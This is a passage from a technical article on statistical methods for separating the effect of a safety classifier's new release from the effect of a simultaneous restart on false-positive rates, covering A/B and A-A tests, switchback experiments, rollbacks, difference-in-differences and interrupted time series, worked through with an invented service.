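where m is the number of requests per user during the test and ρ is the correlation between mistakes on two requests from the same user. With 21 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. The engineers would need about 303,000 requests per arm for the cold comparison and 192,000 for the warm one. The formula assumes that all users send equally many requests. If a few send thousands, the engineers need still more.

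Running the test for longer is a poor substitute for including more people. If the same users stayed four times as long, each would send 84 requests and the design effect would rise to 9.3. The engineers would have four times the data but only about 1.3 times the information. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) derives a similar result for randomised tests and finds that it fits real tests at YouTube. Confidence intervals narrow at the rate the usual formula predicts when different people take part each day, but more slowly when the same people keep returning.

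Engineers can recover some precision by adjusting for what they knew about each user before the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that such an adjustment clearly shortened a canary test of a streaming application. For a safety classifier, engineers could usefully adjust for the number of mistaken flags each user received in the month before the test. The toxicologist's long record of mistaken flags would then explain part of the difference between the arms. The count must use only flags from before the restart, because later flags depend on which version the user was assigned.

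### Looking at the results more than once

People who watch a live test are tempted to stop it as soon as the difference becomes significant, but each check is another chance for a random difference to reach significance. If the two versions have the same false-positive rate, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level have about a 19% probability of showing a significant difference at least once.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated a more extreme case. They had seen developers at Netflix repeat tests designed for a single use. In each of 100 simulated experiments, they drew both arms' data independently from the same distribution, so any difference was due to chance, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. One standard test raised a false alarm in 64 of the experiments,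 and another did so in 57. Their own sequential test, which limits the total risk of a false alarm however often developers check the data, raised none. In one Netflix canary, the sequential test still took only about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. The older method would have taken at least half an hour.

This test is better suited to sudden faults than to small changes in the rate of a rare event. Because the method allows for data with any distribution, estimating a difference to within 0.10 percentage points takes almost 9 million requests per arm, according to the paper's sample-size formula for a single look at the data. Lindon and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the arms' counts directly, which should suit false positives better.

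A team without such methods can choose the end date in advance and test the false-positive rate once, on that date. It should still watch for emergencies from the first minute, such as a surge of blocked requests or a drop in the detection rate, and stop early if needed to protect users. Stopping early because the new version looks better exaggerates its benefit, since the tests that stop for this reason are disproportionately those in which chance favored the new version.

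The end date also has to allow for differences between weekday and weekend use. If the hypothetical service's weekend users ask different questions from its weekday users, it needs at least seven days of measurement after its three-day warm-up.

### Assigning users, sessions or requests

If the system keeps a history of each user, it is normally best to assign each user to either the old or the new version. That version then handles all of the user's requests, and its flags add to the user's risk score as they would in normal service.

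Assigning each request separately works well for a classifier that scores each request on its own text and stores nothing between requests. It also spreads the toxicologist's requests over all the arms, which removes most of the clustering. But if each restarted arm keeps its own memory and receives a random quarter of a user's requests, it records only about a quarter of that user's flags. Fewer users then reach a high score than in the real service, so the measured rates stay too low.

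It can also let one version influence the other. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control. The canary's answer may change the second request, and therefore the control's results. In a safety system, the new version might block a student's question, and the student might reword it and reach the old version. If the old version flags the reworded question, the false positive counts against the old version, even though the new version's block led to the rewording. Assigning versions by session avoids this within a conversation, but splits any memory that lasts from one conversation to the next.

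The comparison also depends on recognising returning users. Microsoft warns that people who clear their cookies can return in the other arm, which makes long-term effects hard to measure. An account is usually a better identifier than a cookie, but someone whose account is blocked may open a new one, with no risk score, and make the same requests in the other arm. The engineers can count accounts that appear in both arms and look for new accounts that repeat requests from old ones. They should analyse people in the arms to which they were first assigned, because leaving out everyone who moved would bias the comparison if blocked users move more often.

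### Separate or shared memory

If the two arms share a cache, the comparison can understate the release's effect. Suppose that 40% of requests in each restarted arm get their verdict from a common cache, which both versions fill equally. Both arms return the same mixture of old and new verdicts for those requests, so a release effect of 0.10 points would appear as 0.06. Shared risk scores cause a less obvious problem, because flags from the old version tighten the threshold for users in the new version's arm.

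Each arm should therefore have its own memory, sized in proportion to its traffic. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #95*, a note by programmers at Google, recommends dividing shared resources along the same lines as the experiment. Likewise, a detector that learns from live traffic should learn only from the traffic in its own arm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies tests of recommendation systems in which data from one arm also trains the algorithm in the other. The simple difference between the arms is then a biased estimate of the effect of giving every user the new algorithm. An anomaly detector that learned "normal" behaviour from both arms would bias the comparison in a similar way.

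Separate memory can also misrepresent the full release if its size is wrong. *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms* (2017) considers a new feature that stores data for each user. The data may fit in the cache when half of the users have the feature, but when all of them do, the cache may overflow and discard entries. The paper suggests monitoring how often the cache discards entries and repeating the test with a larger share of traffic, such as 90% instead of 50%.

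*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) turns this idea into a general check. Companies often release a feature to a growing share of users in several steps, and the paper uses data from those steps to test whether the arms influence each other. If they don't, the estimated effect should not depend on the share. In the invented service, the effect also grows from 0.10 to 0.15 points as the state refills, so the engineers would have to compare steps at the same number of days after a restart. Otherwise they might mistake that growth for one arm influencing the other.

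### Signs that the arms are not comparable

The easiest check is to count the users in each arm. Engineers call an unexpected imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft found one in about 6% of its randomised tests, and LinkedIn used to have one in about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition. Suppose the invented service assigns users evenly to two arms, but the logs contain 14,500 users in the old version's arm and 14,000 in the new one's. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about three of every thousand tests.

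Such a small gap can badly distort the measured rate of a rare event. Suppose the versions are identical, with a rate of 0.70% and 21 requests per user, and the 500 missing users each had one mistaken flag, perhaps because a logging fault drops the records of people whose first request the new version blocks. The new version would then appear to have a rate of 0.55%, a false improvement larger than the real release effect. The engineers should find the cause before they interpret any result, since adjusting the totals does not restore the missing flags. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a method for checking the counts continuously, so that engineers can catch a fault in the assignment early.

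Logging can also differ between arms even when both have the right number of users. *Leaky Abstraction In Online Experimentation Platforms* retells a case in which a change to a website seemed to increase clicks. The change had added a small delay, which gave browsers more time to report each click before they left the page. A new classifier slower than the old one could similarly change which requests reach the log before a time-out. Comparing the number of requests served with the number logged in each arm would reveal this.

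Different hardware is usually a smaller concern for false positives. Google Cloud, writing about experiments on its own machines, found that a poor match of machine types in two clusters skewed the data by 0.2% to 0.3%, enough to invalidate the result for any improvement smaller than 1%. A relative error of 0.3% in a false-positive rate of 1.00% would be only 0.003 percentage points, and Shire and Kim found GPU effects no larger than this for the probes they tested. Balancing the machine types is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

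Other releases can also spoil the comparison. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. Another release that reaches both the old and new versions equally is less harmful, but the measured effect of the update then applies to the service as changed by that release.

### A trial with identical versions

Before testing the new classifier, the engineers should run the whole procedure with the old version in both restarted arms. Davidovich and Chamley recommend such "A-A tests", which a sound set-up should always pass. Graff also recommends them and says that a failure usually means the chosen measurements are poor indicators, though the code may also have an unnoticed fault. For a safety system with state, the trial has to include the restart and the full warm-up, or it won't expose a shared cache or an arm that rebuilds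 its state more slowly.

A statistical test at the 5% level will fail one sound trial in twenty, and passing it does little to rule out a small bias. With 50,000 requests per arm, the test would usually miss a bias of 0.05 points, which is half the size of the cold release effect.

The engineers can check the calculations more easily and precisely with logs from earlier weeks. They can randomly divide the old version's users into two imaginary arms, calculate the difference in false-positive rates, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the differences shows the real standard error, including the effect of clustering, so nobody has to guess the correlation. This check cannot detect faults in the live equipment, so the engineers still need the live trial.

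Davidovich and Chamley also recommend testing a version known to be bad. For a classifier, the engineers could lower the threshold until it flags an extra 0.15% of harmless requests, then check whether their analysis finds the difference. They can use copied traffic so that the test doesn't block real users.

### Scoring copied traffic

Engineers can also copy live traffic instead of splitting users into arms. One version serves each request while the other scores a copy, and the engineers log the second version's verdict but never act on it. Google calls the copying "teeing". This method is as precise as a paired replay but doesn't require storing the text long-term.

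The engineers must start both versions together and give each its own memory so that the restart doesn't affect the comparison. A shared cache would be especially damaging because the silent version would reuse verdicts the live version had just stored, and the two would agree almost perfectly. Google warns that a shared cache can also make the silent version look faster than it is. The silent version's flags must not raise the risk scores that the live version uses, because they would then affect real people.

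Copying traffic to both versions is best for comparing their verdicts on the same requests. But as in a replay, users respond only to the version that served them, so splitting users between the versions is better for measuring the whole effect, including what people do after a refusal.

### Is it acceptable to withhold a safety fix?

A controlled test leaves some people on the old version, which may seem unacceptable if the new one is a safety fix. Suppose the invented service receives 500 harmful requests a day, and the new version detects 90% of them instead of 80%. Ignoring the effect of the restart on detection, keeping three-quarters of the traffic on the old version lets through about 38 harmful requests a day that the new version would have stopped, or about 260 a week. Harmless users on the old version are also blocked by mistake more often.

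Restarting the old version only to improve the measurement adds a risk, because it clears the scores of people who have been probing the system. An attacker with several accounts might also discover that one version is easier to fool. Saving the state and restoring it after the test would shorten the time the scores are missing, but they would still be missing during the test.

The objection depends on the new version being better, which the test is meant to find out. A retrained classifier may miss attacks that the old one caught, and a small first stage limits how many people would be exposed to them. This argument for a small first stage is much weaker when the engineers already have good evidence on detection and only want to know about false positives. Delaying protection against a known attack just to learn how much of a 0.40-point change came from each of two causes would be hard to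 defend.

In that situation, engineers can give everyone the new version, including the fix, and run the old one on copied traffic without acting on its scores. They still learn which harmless requests the old version would have flagged after the same restart. This roughly doubles the computing the classifier needs, and it leaves uncertain how users would have reacted to the old version. If the service cannot run both at once, engineers can answer much of the same question later by replaying stored requests, provided that someone saved the requests and the state before the update.

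When a split is justified, its length and size should depend on the decision it will inform. The engineers can give the untouched arm a smaller share, since measuring the restart effect takes far fewer requests than measuring the release effect. They can also set a detection rate below which the test stops, and tell support staff that it is running. Graff says that Netflix's customer service team tracks canaries because it often gets the first call when one goes wrong. People wrongly blocked by the new classifier will make similar calls, and support staff who know about the test can pass the blocked requests on for review the same day.

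## Alternating versions and staggering restarts when traffic cannot be split

Some services cannot run two versions on separate groups of users. A small operator may have only one copy of its classifier, or a contract may require the same safeguards for every customer. An anomaly detector may have only one baseline, learned from all traffic. Engineers can still compare the versions by running them at different times or in different regions.

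*Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) describes a similar difficulty at a delivery company. DoorDash wanted to test charging a higher delivery fee when couriers are scarce. If only half the customers paid it, the other half would also get faster deliveries, because all customers share the same couriers. A before-and-after comparison would also be unreliable, because promotions and the weather affect delivery times too. DoorDash therefore switches the fee on and off for a whole region at a time.

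### A control restart before the release

The easiest first step is a control restart: the engineers restart the old version some days before the update and change nothing else. In the invented service, the false-positive rate drops from 1.00% to 0.70% on the first day after this restart and returns to 1.00% on the fourth. A week after the control restart, the engineers install the new classifier and restart again. The rate is then 0.60% on the first day and 0.85% on the fourth. Comparing the same day after each restart gives a release effect of −0.10 percentage points on the first day, when the service is cold, and −0.15 on the fourth, when it is warm.

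The control restart also loads any pending edits to settings or word lists. Their effect then appears a week before the release, so nobody can attribute it to the new classifier.

This comparison assumes that a second restart of the old version would have had the same effect as the first, so the state must have time to refill between restarts. If the release came only two days after the control restart, the rate on the day before the release would be 0.80%, and the fall to 0.60% would look half as large as it should. A gap of a week also puts both restarts on the same weekday. The engineers should not change the start-up files during that week, and they should check that about as many users have high risk scores before the second restart as before the first.

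The main weakness is that each version gets only one restart. Suppose that exams, holidays and similar events make the daily rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, on top of sampling noise. The difference between two days' rates would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06 points, more than half the cold release effect. A control restart also weakens protection for up to three days.

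### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment alternates the two versions over many periods in random order. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the method to dairy research of the 1930s and 1940s, where researchers alternated each cow's diet instead of comparing different cows, because cows differ greatly in how much milk they give. Technology companies now do the same with whole cities. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a pricing algorithm on everyone in a city at once, because drivers under the old and new prices would affect each other.

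For the invented service, the engineers group the weeks into pairs. In each pair, they run the old version one week and the new version the other, tossing a coin to decide which comes first. A fixed alternation would be riskier because it could coincide with something else that happens every two weeks, such as a large customer's batch of chemistry questions.

The engineers restart the service at the start of every week, even when the coin flip gives the same version two weeks in a row. Otherwise, the second week would begin warm and keep running on older settings files, unlike the weeks that follow a change of version. Because every week begins the same way, the restart effect cancels out of the comparison. The engineers then discard the first three days of each week and calculate the false-positive rate from the other four.

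Keeping all seven days would bias the result towards zero. The old version would average 0.91% over the week and the new one 0.78%, a difference of 0.136 percentage points instead of the warm effect of 0.15. *Conservative Inference in Switchback Experiments* finds a similar underestimate in models of systems that drift back to their usual level after a disturbance, because the simple average includes days on which the effect has not fully developed.

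After data is discarded, the result no longer describes the discarded days. This is acceptable for a service that rarely restarts, but the cold days also matter in one that restarts every few days. If every period starts on a Monday, the engineers also keep only data from Thursdays to Sundays. Ten-day periods would leave a full week of usable data in each, but twelve of them would take 120 days instead of 84.

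### Choosing the length of a period

Bojinov and colleagues study how long the periods should be when one version's influence lasts into the next period, known as a carryover effect. Short periods leave little data that is free of carryover, and long ones allow few coin tosses. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best schedule tosses a fair coin about once per carryover length, with the first and last stretches twice as long. If a price's effect lasts two hours, the company should toss a coin about every two hours. The analysis uses only the times when the current version has already run for longer than the carryover, which happens when the coin gives the same version twice in a row.

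This schedule would fail for the invented service. Its state takes three days to refill, so the rule gives three-day periods. But the engineers clear the state at every boundary, so each period would end just before the service was warm. They need periods longer than the warm-up. The rule would work if they could change the classifier without restarting, but then there would be no restart effect to remove.

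Overestimating the carryover is safer than underestimating it. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the carryover lasted two periods and the full effect of the treatment was 3. Assuming a carryover of one period gave an average estimate of about 2. Assuming three periods gave estimates that were right on average, but their variance was 50% higher than with the correct length.

They also suggest finding the carryover length by running experiments with different assumed lengths and testing whether the results disagree. But they recommend that such experiments last more than 100 times the carryover, which would be over 300 days for a state that takes three days to refill. The control restart is quicker, because its daily rates show how long the old version takes to settle. The engineers can also repeat the final analysis with four days discarded instead of three. If the result changes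 noticeably, three days may have been too few. *Carryover detection in switchback experimentation* turns this kind of comparison into a formal test.

Hu and Wager analyse systems in which the influence of earlier treatments fades exponentially and so never quite disappears. If the engineers keep all the data, halving the error can require an experiment eight times as long. Discarding the days after each switch reduces this to roughly four times, provided the treatment effect is about the same on the discarded days as on the rest. Hu and Wager note that the best amount to discard depends on the system, and that half of each period may be reasonable. For the invented service, the engineers would discard three days in seven.

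### How many periods are enough

Suppose the engineers run four pairs of weeks and get these invented rates:

| Pair | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% | 0.86% | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.96% | 0.84% | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1.05% | 0.87% | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.97% | 0.83% | −0.14 |
| Average | 1.00% | 0.85% | −0.15 |

The engineers can use a randomisation test to calculate how often the coin tosses alone would produce so large a difference. If the version had no effect, each week's rate would have been the same whichever version ran, so they can recalculate the average difference for each of the 2⁴ = 16 orders that four tosses could have given. Only the actual order and its exact reverse give a difference as large as 0.15 points in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

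No result from four pairs could have given a smaller p-value, even if the new version had removed every false positive. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. With six pairs, which take twelve weeks, it is 2/64, or 0.031, so six is the fewest that can reach the usual 5% level. Even then, the same version must have the lower false-positive rate in all six pairs, because the next smallest p-value is 4/64, or 0.063.

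A paired t-test on the four differences would give a p-value of about 0.001, but it assumes that such differences are normally distributed, which four values can hardly confirm. Tossing a coin for each week instead of each pair of weeks would allow more orders, but one version would get at least six of the eight weeks almost 30% of the time, and gradual drift could then affect the two versions unequally.

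Each version handled about 800,000 harmless requests in the four days that the engineers kept from each week. The unit of analysis is still the week, because requests in the same week share holidays, news and customers. Kastelman and Ramesh likewise average the deliveries in each region and time window before testing for a difference.

DoorDash gets many more units than this because it randomizes each region separately and usually switches every 30 minutes. It chose that interval partly by running tests with two identical versions to see how the margin of error changed with how often it switched. A safety service with three-day risk scores cannot switch that often, but it may have several regions with separate state. Six such regions could each contribute one pair, so the experiment would take two weeks instead of twelve.

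Other changes can still interfere during a long experiment. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) divides the bias in a switchback experiment into carryover from earlier treatments and the effects of other interventions running at the same time. The engineers should avoid other releases near the weekly boundaries and freeze the files that each restart loads.

The weekly restarts also weaken protection. Over twelve weeks, the service would spend 36 of 84 days with some or all of its risk scores missing. If the new version closes a known hole, the experiment would also reopen it for everyone in half the weeks.

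### Why one rollback is weak evidence

A rollback usually involves another restart, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the release, although engineers often treat it as proof if the rate changes back. Suppose the invented service's engineers return to the old classifier a week after the release, when the new one has settled at 0.85%. The old version starts cold, at 0.70% on the first day and 0.80% on the second, both lower than the new classifier's rate. Anyone who stopped looking then would conclude that the release had increased false positives, when it had reduced them by 0.15 points.

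When a service keeps its risk scores in a database, a rollback restores the old software but leaves the scores that the new version produced. If the new version gave high scores to fewer harmless users, the old version will at first have a lower false-positive rate than it would with its own scores. This bias soon fades if the scores are based on three days of flags, but a learned baseline may take weeks to readjust, and allowlist entries may stay until someone removes them.

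Hu and Wager describe a similar bias in ride-hailing. A simple algorithm sends the nearest driver to each job, while a more careful one holds some drivers back for places where demand will soon rise. When the company switches from the careful algorithm to the simple one, the simple one starts with well-placed drivers and does unusually well for a while. When it switches back, the careful algorithm starts with badly placed drivers. An analyst who ignored this could severely underestimate the careful algorithm's benefit.

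Engineers tend to roll back when the rate is at its worst, so regression to the mean can make a rollback look effective. An event that lasted as long as the release, such as a fortnight of exams, would also produce the same rise and fall. A rollback is better evidence if the engineers choose its date in advance, let both versions warm up before comparing them, and then reinstall the new version to see whether the change returns. The repeated switches between good and bad files in Cloudflare's outage were informative for this reason.

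### Staggered releases across regions

An operator with several regions can update one before the others. Suppose regions A and B of another invented service each have their own servers and state. The engineers restart both on the same night but install the new classifier only in A:

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A: restart and release | 1.00% | 0.60% | −0.40 |
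| Region B: restart only | 1.10% | 0.80% | −0.30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.10 |

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. Region B's fall of 0.30 points estimates the effect of the restart and anything else that happened in both regions that night. Subtracting it from A's fall leaves a release effect of −0.10 points. The method compares changes, not levels, so it works even if B's rate is higher than A's throughout. The restart in B serves the same purpose as a fresh baseline.

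The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release, the rate in A would have changed by as many points as the rate in B. When the regions start at different levels, equal changes in points are different changes in percentage terms. B's rate fell by 27%. If a restart lowers the rate by the same percentage everywhere, the old version in A would have shown about 0.73%, and the release effect would be −0.13 points instead of −0.10. The engineers should decide which assumption is more plausible before they see the result. Assuming equal point changes makes sense if the restart removes about the same number of mistaken flags per thousand requests in each region, and assuming equal percentage changes makes sense if it removes the same share of them.

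They can check the assumption by plotting both regions' rates over the previous weeks, which should rise and fall together. They can also calculate the same difference-in-differences for pairs of days without a release, where it should be close to zero. Ordinary days don't show how the regions respond to a restart, so a control restart in both regions on the same night is a more useful check. If A falls by 0.30 points and B by 0.20, the regions respond differently to a restart, and B is a poor comparison for A.

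Even with a good record, the regions might not have stayed parallel after the release. A holiday or a wave of attacks may affect only one of them. Region B may load a different word list when it restarts. Traffic may move from A to B while A is down, bringing B unfamiliar users. Regression to the mean can also break the assumption if the operator updated A first because A had the most complaints. Choosing the first region at random avoids that problem.

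The estimate is also noisier than a simple before-and-after difference because it combines four rates. With 100,000 harmless requests behind each rate, its standard error is about 0.06 points, so an effect of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. More traffic would shrink this error but would not show how much two regions' rates tend to drift apart on their own. The differences calculated for earlier days give a rough idea of that drift.

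### When regions join at different times

Many operators update their regions one after another over several weeks. A common way to analyse the resulting data is a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each region its own baseline, adjusts for changes shared by all regions on each date, and estimates a single effect for the release. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that this estimate is a weighted average of all possible comparisons between two groups over two periods. The estimate has a causal interpretation only if trends are parallel and the effect stays constant over time.

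The trouble comes from comparisons that use an already updated region as the control. In this invented example, both regions would stay at 1.00% without the release. The release lowers the rate by 0.10 points in its first week and by 0.20 in its second:

| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region C, updated in week 1 | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.80% |
| Region D, updated in week 2 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.90% |

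Comparing C with D between weeks 0 and 1 correctly gives −0.10 points. Between weeks 1 and 2, D receives the release and falls by 0.10, but C also falls by 0.10 because its effect is still growing, so with C as the control, the release seems to have no effect in D. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives −0.05 points, which is smaller than the true effect in any region in any week. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows that in more extreme cases the sign can be wrong, with the regression giving a negative number even when every true effect is positive.

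A safety system with state is prone to this problem because the release's effect can change as the state refills, as it does in the main invented service. The remedy is to compare each newly updated region only with regions that still run the old version, then average the results. This requires at least one region to keep the old version until the end and to restart whenever another region receives the release. A region that has rolled back is not a clean control either, because its state may still contain traces of the new version.

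Economists disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, used AI agents to recalculate 1,430 published results from 116 economics papers. Replacing the ordinary regression with one of two newer methods reversed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, but random error explained many of the reversals. Hull estimates that the regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign only 0.7% to 2.4% of the time. Standard errors were 9% larger with one of the newer methods and 40% larger with the other.

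These findings are less reassuring for engineers who need to know the size of an effect. The regression estimate in the example has the right sign but is only half the smallest true effect. Hull also left out results based on fewer than ten effective clusters (groups of related observations) because estimates from so few are unstable. Most operators have fewer than ten regions, few enough that engineers can easily make each comparison by hand and see which regions serve as controls.

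### Comparing the designs

The times below are for the main invented service, whose state refills in three days. The times for the staggered release apply if the service's regions have separate state.

| Design | What it needs | What it separates | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control restart, then release | One extra restart, with no edits to start-up files before the release | The release effect from the restart effect | 11 days, with a week between the restarts | One restart per version, so ordinary variation between weeks can mislead |
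| Switchback experiment | Permission to change versions repeatedly, and a restart at every boundary | The release effect from the restart effect and from gradual drift | 12 weeks for six pairs | Slow, and each restart weakens protection for up to three days |
| Single rollback | A working copy of the old version | The release effect from the restart effect, if both versions are warm and nothing else changed | 4 days after the rollback | The new version's influence may remain in the state |
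| Staggered release with difference-in-differences | At least two regions with separate state, restarted together | The release effect from the restart effect and from events common to all regions | 1 day for the cold effect or 4 for the warm one, plus several weeks of earlier data | The regions might have changed differently anyway |

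## Estimating the cause from records after the change has happened

Engineers often don't investigate what changed the false-positive rate until the new version is already running everywhere. If they stored the requests and risk scores from before the update, a replay is still their best option. Otherwise they have only the logs, in which the release and the restart happened together. They can still rule out many explanations and estimate how far the restart alone would have lowered the rate. The work goes best if they first list everything that changed, then plot the rate, write down how each possible cause would have affected it, and finally test the predictions that differ.

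### Listing the changes and plotting the rate

*Identifying Bad Software Changes via Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Online Service Systems* (2021) found that bad software changes caused about 50.4% of incidents at a large commercial bank. The list of possible causes should therefore start with the operator's own changes and also include outside events, such as holidays, attacks and the arrival of a large customer.

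Each entry needs both the time somebody made the change and the time it began to affect requests. Comparing the file checksums from the last two starts reveals earlier edits that took effect only at the restart.

A plot of the rate by hour shows when the fall began. The invented service receives about 8,300 harmless requests an hour, so it should produce about 83 false positives an hour at a rate of 1.00%, give or take 9, and about 50 at 0.60%. A single hour is enough to notice the fall, but not to distinguish 0.60% from the 0.70% (about 58 false positives) that the old version would have shown after a restart. Hourly figures also vary with the time of day, so the engineers should compare each hour with the same hour a week earlier. They can date the fall from the raw count of flags and save the reviewers' time for measuring its size.

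If the rate began to fall at 20:00 and the restart came at 02:00, something else started the fall. If the two happened at the same time, that is weaker evidence that the restart was the cause, because events can coincide by chance. Cloudflare's status page, for example, happened to fail during an unrelated outage. Plotting the rate separately for each subject and each large customer can show whether the fall was general or confined to one group.

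### Testing the predictions that differ

For the invented service, the engineers might write down these predictions before looking any further:

| Possible cause | Expected course of the rate | Where the fall should appear | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Falls at the restart and stays lower | All users | Similar requests get different scores |
| Cleared risk scores | Falls at the restart and recovers over three days | Users with high scores before the restart | Thresholds change but scores do not |
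| Word list edited earlier | Falls at the restart and stays lower | Requests containing the deleted terms | The file's checksum differs from the previous start |
| End of an exam period | Falls when the exams end | Students' chemistry questions | Fewer such questions |
| New reviewing guidelines | Falls when reviewers adopt them | Borderline requests | Old requests also look less often wrongly flagged after relabelling |

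Several of these causes predict a fall on the first day, so that fall cannot help the engineers choose among them. They can learn more by dividing users according to the risk score they had before the restart. Suppose they find these invented counts of false positives:

| Score before the restart | Day before | Day after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 343 | −66% |
| Not high | 1,000 | 857 | −14% |
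| All users | 2,000 | 1,200 | −40% |

Clearing the scores could not have reduced false positives in the second group, because the ordinary threshold already applied to them. Something else, perhaps the new classifier, lowered that group's count by 14%. If it also removed 14% of the first group's false positives, the restart accounts for about 600 of the drop of 800.

This test has two weaknesses. People have high scores because the service flagged them recently, so regression to the mean would lower their flag count somewhat even without a restart. The engineers can measure this effect by counting high-score users' flags on the day after each of several ordinary nights. The fall in the second group is also uncertain. A drop of 143 flags is 3.3 standard errors if all requests are independent, but only about 1.8 if clumping doubles the variance and the count also varies by 4% from day to day.

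### Interrupted time series

An analyst can also use records from before a change to forecast what would have happened without it. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the earlier measurements, extends it past the change and compares it with the later measurements. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) demonstrate the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They estimate from 59 months of hospital admissions that acute coronary events fell by 11% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 14%).

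The regression has four terms. The version below is the one in their *Corrigendum* (2020):

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ.

Yₜ is the outcome at time T, here the false-positive rate, and T₀ is the time of the change. Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the slope before the change, β₂ the jump at the change, and β₃ the change in slope afterwards.

The original article had T instead of T − T₀ in the last term, which makes β₂ easy to misread. Suppose the invented service's engineers start counting 30 days before the release and fit the model to those days and the first four days after the release. The rate drops by 0.40 percentage points and then climbs by 0.083 points a day. With the original equation, β₂ would be −0.40 − 0.083 × 30, or about −2.9 points, a drop larger than the entire false-positive rate. With the corrected equation, β₂ is −0.40.

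Regular patterns and autocorrelation in daily data can make the result misleading. If people ask fewer work questions at weekends, for example, the comparison is biased when one period contains more weekends than the other. A separate term for each day of the week corrects for this. Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring days to resemble each other. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional day between them, 30 days of data provide about as much information as 10 independent days, and ordinary standard errors will be too small. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking for autocorrelation after adjusting for the season, which often explains most of it.

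The method can separate two causes only if they begin at different times. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, estimates a separate jump and slope for each of two interventions. The city introduced a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and wider public health measures in January 2020. The estimated jumps in monthly cases per 100,000 people are −0.75 at the first date and −1.36 at the second. The researchers found strong autocorrelation and adjusted their standard errors for it.

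If both interventions had begun in the same month, their X variables would have been identical, and the regression could have estimated only the sum of the two jumps. The variables for the release and the restart are likewise identical on every day, so a longer series does not help separate their effects.

The shape of the change over the next few days does help, because cleared state refills. The engineers can replace the change of slope with the share of the state still missing, Mₜ, which is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the first three days and 0 on all others:

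Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃Mₜ.

For the invented service's rates of 0.60%, 0.68%, 0.77% and 0.85%, the lasting part β₂ is −0.15 points and the fading part β₃ is −0.25. A fall that fades as fast as the risk scores refill is hard to attribute to a classifier that stays the same throughout. The lasting part is more ambiguous, because an edited word list would also produce it. The release could also have a fading effect if people spent the first few days testing the new classifier with odd but harmless requests.

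The engineers should take the refill time from past restarts or from the system's design. If they try several shapes and keep the one that fits best, they may fit chance variation. Lopez Bernal and colleagues give the same advice for choosing among jumps, slopes and temporary changes. They say that choosing a model from the outcome data is one of the main ways to find an effect that is not there.

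### Choosing the days to compare

Economists call a similar design regression discontinuity in time, and Catherine Hausman and David Rapson wrote a paper of practical advice on it in 2017. *Regression Discontinuity and Event Studies in Time Series* (2017), a blog post about their paper, stresses the design's connection to the older event study, in which an analyst models the period before an event, forecasts the period after it and attributes any systematic forecast error to the event. Both designs require the analyst to decide how many days to include.

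For the invented service, the estimated fall depends heavily on the length of the window. It is 0.40 points when comparing one day on each side of the change, 0.22 when comparing averages over a week on each side, and 0.17 over a month. The classifier is the same in all three comparisons, but the longer windows contain a smaller share of cold days. Longer windows also include more unrelated events and make it less plausible that the trend is straight. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that adding data from a time when the trend was different can make the forecast worse.

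As in a switchback experiment, the engineers can leave out the first three days after the restart. The estimated fall is then 0.15 points for any longer window. They should also leave out the last minutes before the shutdown if the service had already begun to turn requests away. The analyst must then assume that the earlier trend would have continued across the gap. A gap of three days is usually harmless, but a detector that takes a month to relearn would need a gap so long that much else could change during it.

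### Comparison with earlier restarts

Many services restart for routine maintenance without installing anything new. The old version's behaviour after those restarts is a good guide to what it would have done if it had restarted without the update on the night of the release. Suppose the example service's logs contain 19 such restarts, each at least three days after the previous restart. The false-positive rate fell by an average of 0.30 percentage points from the day before each restart to the day after, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

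The fall after the update was 0.40 points, or 0.10 more than the average. To judge whether 0.10 is a lot, the engineers need the prediction error, which combines the usual variation of a single restart with the uncertainty in the average:

0.06 × √(1 + 1/19) ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

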